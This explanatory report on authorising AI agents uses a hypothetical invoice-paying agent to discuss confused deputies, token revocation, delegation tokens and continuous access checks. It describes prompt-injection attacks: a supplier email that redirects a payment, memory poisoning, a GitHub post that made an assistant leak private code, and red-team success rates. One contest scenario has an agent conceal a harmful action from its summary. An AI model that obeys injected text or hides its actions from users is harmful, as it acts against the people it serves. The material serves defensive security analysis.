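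Labels would not stop the message to the managers, because they were entitled to see each record separately. The sentence combining the records is more sensitive than either one, but its label carries only the restrictions the records already had. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in existing mechanisms. Labels can also block useful work. The £2,130 in the agent's query to Harlow came from the ledger, which Harlow has no right to see, so a strict system would hold the query until an authorised person released the figure.

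## When text the agent reads changes what it does

During the invoice run, the agent reads emails from people outside the firm, and one email led it to pay Harlow Paper £180 more than the ledger showed. Harlow was honest, but a dishonest sender can email the clerk's mailbox too. Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. If it works, the agent carries out a stranger's instruction with the clerk's permissions. Programmers faced a simpler form of this problem long before language models existed.

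### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

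Hardy found no easy place to put a check. If the compiler refused to write debugging notes to the system directory, it would block people who had a right to put files there. If it refused to overwrite only the billing file, programmers would have to update the compiler whenever someone added another sensitive file. The code was correct when they wrote it, but became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

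In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and couldn't indicate which one to use for a particular file. He called it a confused deputy, a program that someone can trick into using authority that person lacks. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

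### Why an agent is a confused deputy

In the invoice run, the harness holds the clerk's token, but the model takes direction from text, including text written by strangers. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions with outside data in a single input. Permission to read an email doesn't include permission to take instructions from it, as Surapani and colleagues point out, but nothing in the model's input enforces that difference.

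Tymshare's programmers knew that the compiler's statistics were for the company and its debugging notes were for the customer, and only lacked a way to tell the operating system. The agent's case is harder in this respect, because a model writes a payment request after reading the clerk's sentence, the ledger and a series of emails, and the harness usually has no reliable record of which of these led to the request. Asking the model to declare whose authority it is using wouldn't help much if it has already mistaken a supplier's instruction for the clerk's.

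The effect can also be delayed, because some agents save notes from one run to use in later ones, and text from a hostile email may end up in those notes. Surapani and colleagues cite research in which agents were sometimes more vulnerable to text planted in their memory than to a direct attack, because the model treated the false entry as established context.

### How a supplier's email could redirect a payment

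Suppose a cleaning company, one of the firm's 400 suppliers, emails the clerk about an invoice it says is overdue. The email contains text that the model treats as an instruction to pay the company £4,800, although the firm owes it nothing. The agent opens the email at 18:30, and the software makes its usual checks.

| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the email | Does the token allow it to read the clerk's mail? | Yes |
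| The model writes a call to create_payment | Is this one of the agent's tools? | Yes |
| The payment service receives the request | Is the token valid, and does its scope cover payments? | Yes |
| The payment service looks up the payee | Is the cleaning company a supplier on file? | Yes |
| The payment service compares the amount with the limit | Is it under £5,000? | Yes |

The cleaning company had no permission to create payments. It got a payment created by writing to a person whose agent had that permission, without anyone stealing a password or forging a token.

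The supplier list and the £5,000 limit still contain the damage, and matching payments to approved invoices would block this payment. The firm has less protection against a hostile email meant to obtain information instead of money. The agent can read the ledger and send mail to any address, so such an email might lead it to send the firm's supplier prices to a competitor.

The clerk might also fall for a false invoice. But she can tell her employer's messages from a supplier's, so she would be unlikely to follow a cleaning company's instructions about the ledger.

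In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies published guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, that describes a hypothetical attack on a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments without setting off any alert. The payment log would look normal, since it would show a valid token and a supplier the organisation already uses.

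In this scenario the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. They accurately record actions that the trusted agent took. Records that name the agent separately from its user would help an investigator, but they wouldn't show whose text had prompted the payment.

### A fault in the model or in authorisation

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation. The agent has the clerk's authority over the firm's payments, which the supplier lacks. No component checks whether the supplier may direct a payment before the agent acts on the supplier's email, so outside text can direct a payment with the clerk's authority. Even a perfect detector of untrusted text would not supply this check, since the agent has to read suppliers' emails to do its job.

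They add that the damage from a successful attack depends more on what the agent can do at that moment than on how clever the text is. A model that fails a few percent of the time may be good enough for drafting text, but not for payments that a firm can't reverse, because the attacker can keep trying. They would keep training and filters to make attacks rarer, but would rely mainly on a fixed check between the model and the action, such as a rule that narrows the agent's permissions after it has read certain material.

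Wei and Xiong describe injection as an attempt to make data act as authority, and argue that authorisation should be the main means of controlling agents, ahead of training the model to behave well. They have specified such a system but haven't measured one in operation.

The opposing view is that the trouble starts when the model mistakes an email for an instruction. If it never made that mistake, hostile email would do no more harm than it does to a clerk who ignores it. Developers can train models to prioritize instructions from the developer and the user over text that arrives through tools, and can add filters that inspect the text first. This approach helps with tasks such as writing email, where it is hard to state in advance which messages the agent should be allowed to send. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for agents that use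 a web browser, after none of the attacks in 129 test scenarios succeeded against it in Anthropic's own software.

OpenAI has been more cautious, writing that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### Tests on models from 2024 and 2025

CAISI's tests from January 2025 are dated, but they show why a low attack success rate can mislead. CAISI tested an agent running on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent encounters a hostile instruction while doing a legitimate task. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best of these worked 81% of the time. The new attacks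 also worked in the other simulated workplaces, which they weren't designed for.

CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks, including running a malicious program and sending out a login code. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so an attacker who can repeat an attempt has a better chance of succeeding.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a later contest with many more attackers, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them released in 2025. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read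 and omits it from the summary.

The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the contest, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

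Unlike a dishonest supplier, the contestants could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks of this kind. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the agent's replies. In the invoice run, the agent exchanged emails with Harlow over several hours, which would give a dishonest supplier a chance to adapt.

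### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models do much better on attacks that people have already collected. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports results on 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan chose from its contests because they worked on many models. With a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% against Opus 5. With 15 attempts, the rates rose to 1.0% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

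OpenAI's models also resist attacks better when the text comes from the user than when it comes from outside. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in tool results and other content worked 3.77% of the time, and about 3% of the time on two related models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol failed just under 3% of the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate. These tests differ from Gray Swan's, so we can't use them to compare the companies.

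The results change when the attacker can practise. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker, which it trains on a fixed set of 40 coding scenarios and then gives 200 attempts at each. In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The filter in the last column inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model | Success of the older attacker | Success of the stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with the filter on |
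|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The jump for Opus 5 resembles the one CAISI found in January 2025, even though Opus 5 is far better at resisting known attacks. The filter helped two of the models a lot, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive, because real attackers can't normally rehearse on their target and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

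When a separate safety filter suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves a cyberattack, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model handled about 64% of the requests in the stronger attacker's test, and all the successful attacks were against it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and no attack in them worked. This is good evidence that training helps, although those requests may have contained easier attacks, since the filter had diverted the more suspicious ones. A customer would still be exposed to the attacks that worked on the older model, because it is part of the product.

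Anthropic's best result came from a browser test of Fable 5.1 with extra safeguards, in which no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Without those safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. The attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who had practised on them. One of the safeguards was a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The classifier is a trained model, which supports the case for better training, but it examines the agent's action separately, which is close to what the authorisation side recommends.

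In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including one of Google's Gemini 4 models, in simulated business tasks. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks.

Small success rates can still matter because an attacker can send the same email to many firms. If 1,000 agents read it, on average one will obey at a 0.1% success rate, and thirty will at 3%. These rates come from unusually strong attacks, so an ordinary fraudster would probably succeed less often. Training and filters have made known attacks much less likely to succeed, but the measurements don't show that the problem is solved, and the agent's permissions still determine how much a successful attacker can take.

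Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that prompt injection may have no complete solution. Whether an agent should share information depends on the context, and an attacker can supply a false context that makes a forbidden disclosure look legitimate. If the defender tightens the rules to prevent this, the agent will also refuse some legitimate requests.

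Authorisation rules involve a similar trade-off. The invoice-matching rule would stop the cleaning company's £4,800 payment however convincing its email was, but it would also delay Harlow's legitimate £2,310 payment.

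## When the agent keeps running after the user has left

The clerk went home at 17:05, and the agent was able to pay Harlow Paper at 20:16 because its harness held credentials that still worked after she left. Even if every supplier is honest and the model makes no mistakes, the firm may have changed what the clerk can authorise by the time the agent acts.

### Logging out, expiry and revocation

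Logging out ends the clerk's session in the invoicing application, but the agent doesn't use that session. The agent's harness has its own access token and a refresh token to renew it, so logging out has no effect on the agent unless a developer has tied those tokens to the clerk's session.

The agent also keeps running after its access token expires, as long as the refresh token works. In Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations, an access token usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes and a refresh token 14 days or more (Mohammad, 2024, *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold*). With one-hour access tokens, the invoice run needs five renewals before 23:00, none of which involve the clerk.

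Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a message that a program can send to the authorisation server when it no longer needs a token, for instance because the user has logged out. If the harness sent this message when the clerk left at 17:05, the agent would lose its access and the invoices would wait until morning, so the developer of an unattended agent has a reason to leave it out.

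An administrator can also revoke tokens, but this may not take effect immediately. The standard requires authorisation servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens, because access tokens can be built in two ways. Some are only references, which the payment service looks up on the authorisation server each time, and the result shows whether the token is still valid. Others contain everything the payment service needs to make its decision. This saves a query on every request, but the payment service receives no notice of a revocation unless the firm builds an extra connection to send it.

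According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), an access token that an attacker already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator who suspects an attack disables the user's account and revokes the refresh tokens.

| Event | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| The clerk logs out | None, unless the harness cancels its tokens at the same time |
| The access token expires | None, if the refresh token still works |
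| An administrator revokes only the refresh token | The agent loses access when its current access token expires |
| An administrator revokes the access token | The agent loses access at once if the service looks up every token, and otherwise when the token expires |
| Someone shuts down the harness | The agent stops, but a copy of its tokens would still work |

The run continues even when the payment service refuses a request. The model receives the refusal as another tool result and may try again, look for a different tool, or go back to reading mail. The coding agent that made 67 more requests shows how long this can last. To stop an agent completely, the firm has to shut down the agent's harness, and it should also revoke the tokens.

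### Losing payment rights at 19:30

Suppose the firm is moving the clerk to another team, and an administrator removes her right to make payments at 19:30. Her tokens last 60 minutes, starting at 17:00. To make the effect easier to see, suppose the agent has a large backlog instead of 14 invoices and makes two payments a minute until 23:00.

At 19:30 the agent is using a token from 19:00, which the payment service will accept until 20:00. The harness then asks for a new one. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes renewal as an opportunity to look again at whether the user should have access. If the authorisation server checks the clerk's rights at that point, it refuses to renew the payment permission, and the agent has made

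30 minutes × 2 payments = 60 payments

since she lost the right to authorise any. But the authorisation server may check only that the refresh token is valid and that the clerk still has an account, which she does. It then renews the token at 20:00, 21:00 and 22:00, and the total becomes

210 minutes × 2 payments = 420 payments.

If the payment service instead looks up the clerk's current rights before every payment, the agent stops at 19:30. At most, a payment already in progress might go through.

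| When the system checks the clerk's rights | Agent can pay until | Payments after 19:30 |
|---|---|---|
| At every payment | 19:30 | None, or one in progress |
| At every token renewal | 20:00 | 60 |
| Only at 17:00 | 23:00 | 420 |

In the original run, the £2,310 payment to Harlow at 20:16 goes through only if nobody has checked the clerk's rights since 17:00.

With a check at renewal, the number of late payments is at most the payment rate times the token's lifetime, or 2 per minute × 60 minutes = 120. This happens when the clerk loses her rights just after a renewal. If she is equally likely to lose them at any moment, the average is 60, as in the example. A clerk who pays one invoice every five minutes would make only six payments in half an hour, and she would probably know she was changing jobs. An hour's delay was a reasonable compromise at her speed, but an agent can do much more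 in that time.

### Old decisions and continuous checks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that when a system checks permissions once at startup, and not each time the agent uses a tool, an attacker can exploit what they call a stale "allow" decision. In their hypothetical example, an organisation has an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and gives it broad access at startup. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent continues to rely on stored decisions and can use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

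The clerk's case shows that a stale decision can cause trouble without an attacker. The decision needn't be stored in a token. To save time, a payment service might cache the clerk's permission to make payments and reuse it for an hour, so even a check at every payment would return the old answer. The agencies recommend that a central service decide each request while the agent is running, but this helps only if that service has up-to-date information about the clerk.

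Park and Sandhu (2004) described the underlying problem in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, long before AI agents existed. Classic access control checks permission before access begins, and the access then continues for some time without another check. They were partly concerned with digital music and e-books, where one permission might cover hours of use. Their alternative, usage control, adds ongoing authorisation, in which the system repeats its decision continuously or at intervals and can end the use if the answer changes. For example, it can keep checking whether someone has revoked the permission. They noted that systems rarely did this.

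Besides the user's rights, usage control also covers conditions and obligations. Conditions are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. Obligations are things the user must do, such as keeping an advertisement open while logged in. Use can also change what the system allows next, as when each song played reduces a prepaid balance.

For the invoice run, a firm could allow payments only before 21:00, require the clerk to stay reachable, and give the run a balance of 14 payments. The balance would limit the damage even if news of the 19:30 change never arrived. If the agent had already made nine payments, it could make only five more. South recommends limits of this kind for agents because nobody can guarantee prompt revocation everywhere, and a fast agent can do a great deal before a token expires. However, the firm has to know roughly how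 many payments the job needs, and the limit doesn't ensure that the agent makes the right ones.

Payments take only a moment, so checking before each one is almost as effective as checking continuously. Ongoing authorisation adds more when a single action, such as a large download, takes a long time. It also helps if the firm treats the whole run as one period of use, because a change in the clerk's rights could then end the run instead of only blocking the next payment.

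### Credentials that expire sooner

The firm could use shorter-lived tokens. With five-minute tokens and a check at every renewal, the agent could make at most ten payments after the clerk lost her rights. But a six-hour run would need 72 tokens instead of six, and the agent would have to stop if the authorisation server went down for ten minutes. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found they made its services less reliable and worse to use without eliminating the risk.

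A firm can also tie the credential to the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the task is complete, and Silverlock adds a maximum lifetime that renewal can't extend. This is clearly better than a refresh token that still works two weeks after the agent has paid the last invoice.

At 19:30, though, the job isn't complete, so the agent's credential is still valid. Task credentials end access when the work ends, but the firm needs another check to catch changes that happen during the work. It also needs a reliable way to tell when the work is over. If the credential lasts until the model produces its final answer, an agent that keeps trying a hopeless task will keep its access, up to the maximum the firm has set.

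### Sending news of a change to other systems

The authorisation server can tell the payment service that something has changed, rather than wait for a token to expire. The Shared Signals Framework standardises how such messages are sent between systems that different companies may run. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports that it was approved with two companion standards, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) for changes to sessions and another for changes to accounts. The OpenID Foundation approved all three on 2 September 2025, according to its *Shared Signals Working Group* page.

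Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define the messages. One reports that a session has ended, and others report a changed password or a device that no longer meets the firm's security rules. The most useful one for the clerk's case reports a change to information in a token, and their example is a user's new role. The standard covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents. In the invoice run, it would work like this:

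1. At 19:30 the administrator removes the clerk's payment rights.
2. The authorisation server sends the payment service a message that identifies the token and gives her new role.
3. The payment service records the change.
4. When the agent next tries to pay, the payment service refuses, although the token doesn't expire until 20:00.

Both systems have to support this message, and they may not. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for products meant to work together. It covers ended sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but not changed roles. A product doesn't have to support all three. The firm could send a message ending the clerk's session instead, but this might also cut off the agent's access to mail and the ledger.

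Microsoft runs a large system based on CAEP, which at first focused on its mail, file-sharing and chat services. Those services receive a message when an administrator disables an account or revokes a user's refresh tokens, when a password changes, and in a few other cases. Microsoft aims for an almost immediate response but says it can take up to 15 minutes, which would allow 30 payments in the example. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, announced the same system for Azure DevOps, a service for software developers, where access could previously last up to an hour after an administrator disabled an account.

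Because services can now reject a token before it expires, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours in these sessions. Microsoft says this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) finds this reasoning sound only if applications support the system.

Losing one permission wouldn't trigger any of Microsoft's urgent messages, because the clerk's account is still active and her password hasn't changed. If her right to make payments came from membership of a group, Microsoft says that removing her from the group could take up to a day to have an effect. A payment service that worked this way might let the agent continue until 23:00 and make all 420 payments. Ordinary one-hour tokens with a check at renewal would stop the agent sooner. The administrator can avoid the delay by revoking the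 clerk's sessions by hand, but she has to know that this is necessary.

After such a revocation, the service rejects the token and sends the program back to Microsoft's login service, which prompts the user to log in again. This is a minor nuisance for someone at a desk, but it stops an unattended agent until somebody logs in.

Revocation is harder still when an agent hands part of its work to other agents. South describes tokens that let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the server that issued the original. The invoice agent could give a helper a copy that only allows reading the ledger. This becomes a problem when someone revokes the invoice agent's access, because the issuing server may have no record of the helper's copy. In October 2025, a month after the Shared Signals standards became final, South called revocation in such systems largely unsolved and saw those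 standards as part of a possible solution.

### Asking the clerk on her phone

Some decisions need the clerk or someone with her authority. In the OAuth process for connecting the printing service, the customer's browser took her to the login page. When an agent is working at 20:16, no clerk is at a browser to be sent there. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a way to ask her through another device. The method, called CIBA, lets a person use a program on one device and log in and give consent on another.

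South recommends CIBA for agents that need approval hours or days after the user started them. For the payment to Harlow, the steps would be:

1. The harness asks the authorisation server for the clerk's approval, with a message that gives the payee, the amount and the difference from the ledger.
2. The authorisation server sends the request to her phone.
3. She confirms her identity and approves or refuses.
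4. The harness learns the result, either by asking the authorisation server at intervals or because the server contacts it.

The agent can work on other invoices while it waits. The firm also gets a record of what it asked the clerk and what she answered, which a refresh token can't provide.

CIBA doesn't ensure that she is available, however. She may be asleep or on a train, and if she does answer, she probably doesn't have the invoice and the ledger in front of her. Too many requests can also lead people to approve them without reading them.

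After 19:30, the clerk can still unlock her phone and approve the payment, but she no longer has the right to authorise it. CIBA can establish that she agreed, but the firm must separately check whether her agreement is enough. If it isn't, the request should go to somebody else. South gives the example of an agent that needs an exception for a signing bonus above the company's limit and sends the request to the person who can grant it.

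### Runs that last for weeks

That bonus is part of a longer example in which an agent prepares for a new employee. Over several days or weeks, it orders equipment from the IT department, creates a record in the personnel system and enrols the employee in benefits. South argues that short-lived tokens tied to a user's session can't support this. The agent needs a lasting identity, separate from that of the person who started it, so it can log in to each service throughout the process. South calls this durable delegated authority.

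This seems right for work that belongs to the organisation rather than one person. If the manager who started the process changes jobs in the second week, the new employee still needs a laptop. The invoice run is a smaller case of the same problem, because the firm still owes its suppliers money after the clerk loses her payment rights. If the run ends at 19:30, the firm's decision about the clerk is upheld but the bills go unpaid, and if it continues, the agent pays them under authority the clerk no longer has. The firm could avoid both by pausing the payments until another member of staff takes over the run.

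A lasting identity makes such a handover possible, but it also removes a natural end point. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, imagines an auditor asking why an agent read customer data on day 45, when its task ended on day 10 and the employee left on day 30. The organisation can only reply that the token was valid for 90 days. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity products for agents, but the example describes a real gap. A credential that expired with the task would have prevented the access on day 45. If the task had still been running, the employee's departure should have led someone to review it.

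South also warns that a lasting identity is valuable to an attacker, who could use it in several systems for a long time. Revoking the identity's current token isn't enough, because it may remain registered and able to obtain another. The organisation has to delete the identity itself and make sure every connected service removes its access.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

In August 2025, an attacker used long-lived credentials like these on a large scale. Drift is an AI chat agent for sales and marketing, owned by the software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025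 and stole the tokens.

Google's security researchers describe the attack in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Starting as early as 8 August and continuing until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other services. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. The researchers later found that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

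These accounts don't describe Drift's AI doing anything wrong. The attacker had the tokens and could send requests directly, without tricking the model. An ordinary program with the same stored tokens would have created the same exposure, so the theft is evidence about long-lived delegated credentials, not about agent misbehavior.

Kolhe treats the theft as an example of authorisation that outlasts its purpose, and says that many of the tokens were months old. That explanation fits customers that had stopped using Drift, but many others presumably still used it and wanted it to have access. For them, checking current permissions before every request, which would stop the invoice agent at 19:30, would not have stopped the attacker, because nobody had withdrawn Drift's permission.

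Short-lived access tokens alone wouldn't have helped much either, since the attacker also had refresh tokens. It is safer to bind each token to a secret key that stays with the legitimate program or device, so that a copied token is useless without the key. Office 365 for IT Pros describes a Microsoft feature that does this for devices to stop attackers from using stolen refresh tokens. Binding might have protected Drift's customers if Salesloft had kept the keys out of the intruders' reach. Without that protection, the attacker could have gone on exporting data until somebody noticed and revoked the tokens, which took 12 days.

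## Whose identity an agent's action carries

An auditor may read the payment service's log entry for 20:16 to find out who paid Harlow Paper £180 more than the ledger showed. The entry could name the clerk, the agent or both, depending on which credential the firm gave the harness. The credential also affects what the agent can do and how an administrator can stop it.

### The clerk's credential, the agent's account, or both

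The quickest arrangement is to let the agent use the clerk's own credential, such as her password or a token from her login. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin et al., 2020), the standard for exchanging one token for another, calls this impersonation. The payment service cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk, so the log records that she made a payment three hours after she went home.

A firm can restrict an agent that impersonates a user with a token. Jones and colleagues point out that such a token can have a narrow scope or a short life, or work only once. Kalyanasundaram objects in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that an impersonating agent gets all of the user's permissions and that nobody can give it fewer, but this is true only if the agent has her password. Even when the firm restricts the agent, the log will still name the user as the actor.

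Broad permissions can do harm no matter whose identity an agent uses. In May 2025, security researchers planted instructions in a public post on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and got an AI assistant to leak the contents of its user's private projects. Kalyanasundaram blames the lack of an identity and permission boundary around the assistant. The permissions seem more important than the identity, since an access token limited to the public project would have protected the private ones even if it had been issued in the user's name.

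NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments about agents, reports that people commonly hand their credentials to agents. It warns that this undermines non-repudiation, which means having strong enough evidence that someone can't later deny a transaction. If an agent can log in as a clerk, the clerk can plausibly blame the agent for any payment made under her name.

The firm can instead give the agent its own account, like the service account that runs the nightly payment job. The log then names the agent, and an administrator can suspend the agent's account without affecting the clerk's access. But if twenty clerks share the agent, the payment log doesn't show which of them started the run. The account also needs enough permissions for all twenty, so a junior clerk with no right to pay suppliers could ask the agent to do it, which makes the agent a confused deputy.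 And when the administrator removes the first clerk's payment rights at 19:30, the agent keeps making payments because it never used her rights.

An account like this can give weeks-long runs the lasting identity they need. Kalyanasundaram would require every agent to have a unique identity and a named person or team responsible for it. Service accounts often lack such an owner.

The remaining option is delegation, in which the token names both the clerk and the agent. The agent keeps its own identity, and the payment service can detect that the agent is acting for her.

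| Credential | What the service sees | What the log can record | What an administrator can revoke separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's own | The clerk | The clerk paid Harlow | The agent's token, if it has one of its own and someone can identify it. With a shared password, nothing |
| The agent's own account | The agent | The agent paid Harlow | The agent's access, for all its users at once |
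| A token naming both | The clerk and the agent | The agent paid Harlow for the clerk | This agent's right to act for this clerk |

The last row holds only if the payment service reads both names and writes both to its log. Many ordinary OAuth tokens also include a client_id field, which identifies the program that requested the token. That may be enough to distinguish the agent from the clerk's browser, but every copy of the agent may share the same identifier.

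### Exchanging the clerk's token for one that names the agent

Jones and colleagues define how a program can obtain a delegation token. In the invoice run, it could work like this:

1. The harness gets a token that identifies the clerk when she starts the run at 17:00. This is the subject token.
2. The harness also has a token that identifies the agent, called the actor token.
3. It sends both to the authorisation server and asks for permission to create payments at the payment service.
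4. The authorisation server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this clerk. The clerk's token can help by listing who may act for her, in a field called "may_act".
5. The authorisation server issues a new token that names both.

If the harness sends only the clerk's token, the result is impersonation, because the authorisation server has no actor to name. With both, the contents of the new token might look like this:

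```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.firm.example",
  "sub": "accounts-clerk@firm.example",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp": 1796156400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent@firm.example"
  }
}
```

The "iss" field names the authorisation server that issued the token, and "aud" names the service that should accept it. The "sub" field names the clerk as the subject, and "act" names the agent as the current actor. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 20:20 on 1 December 2026.

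Jones and colleagues give an example of a token that lasts one minute. They allow the authorisation server to add a refresh token for runs that continue without the user. They warn that the exchange doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, so revoking the clerk's original token won't necessarily cancel the agent's.

### What the token leaves out

If the authorisation server signs the token, the payment service can be confident that the server agreed to let this agent create payments for this clerk until 20:20. Someone else could still be presenting a stolen copy, as happened with Drift's tokens.

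The token also omits the task, the payee, the amount and what the clerk intended. It would cover both Harlow's £2,310 and the cleaning company's false £4,800, and the log would correctly name the clerk and the agent each time.

That still helps an investigator, who would know to examine the agent's run and ask the clerk what she had requested. With an impersonation token, the investigator might begin by accusing her.

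Newer formats can carry more detail. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that replaces broad scopes with specific permissions. A token in that format might name Harlow and £2,310, but the authorisation server couldn't sensibly issue it until Harlow had confirmed the amount at 20:15.

### Agents that start other agents

An agent may divide its work among other agents. Suppose the invoice agent starts a helper to make payments, and the helper exchanges the invoice agent's token for one of its own. The new token's "act" field names the helper and contains a second "act" field naming the invoice agent. The log can then show that the helper paid Harlow, that the invoice agent had started the helper, and that both were working for the clerk.

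Under the standard, the payment service must consider only the main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the payment. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the firm couldn't use their names to refuse payments that came through an agent that reads outside email, even though such a rule might stop some prompt injection. McGuinness (2026), in the draft extension *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that the different kinds of OAuth token also have no consistent way to describe these relationships or identify an actor's type.

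Whatever the token records about the chain, each handover should only narrow the authority, a rule known as attenuation. If P₀ is the set of actions the clerk's credential permits, P₁ the invoice agent's and P₂ the helper's, then

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀.

A helper that can only read the ledger obeys this rule. Kalyanasundaram considers token exchange the right tool because each agent can trade its token for one that grants less access. The token exchange standard allows this but doesn't require it, so the authorisation server has to enforce the rule. A2A, the protocol for communication between agents, doesn't enforce it either. According to Wei and Xiong, its signed "agent card" establishes who an agent claims to be but doesn't limit the authority that another agent passes to it.

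### Five helpers and one budget

Attenuation doesn't limit what a group of agents can do together. Suppose the firm lets the whole run spend £5,000 that evening. The invoice agent starts five helpers and gives each a token with a £5,000 spending limit. No helper has more authority than the invoice agent, so every handover obeys the rule, yet together they can spend

5 × £5,000 = £25,000.

If L is the run's limit and L₁ to L₅ are the helpers' limits, attenuation requires only that each helper's limit be no greater than L, but to protect the budget the firm needs L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + L₅ ≤ L. In Wei and Xiong's smallest version of the problem, two agents may each make one purchase, so together they can buy two things.

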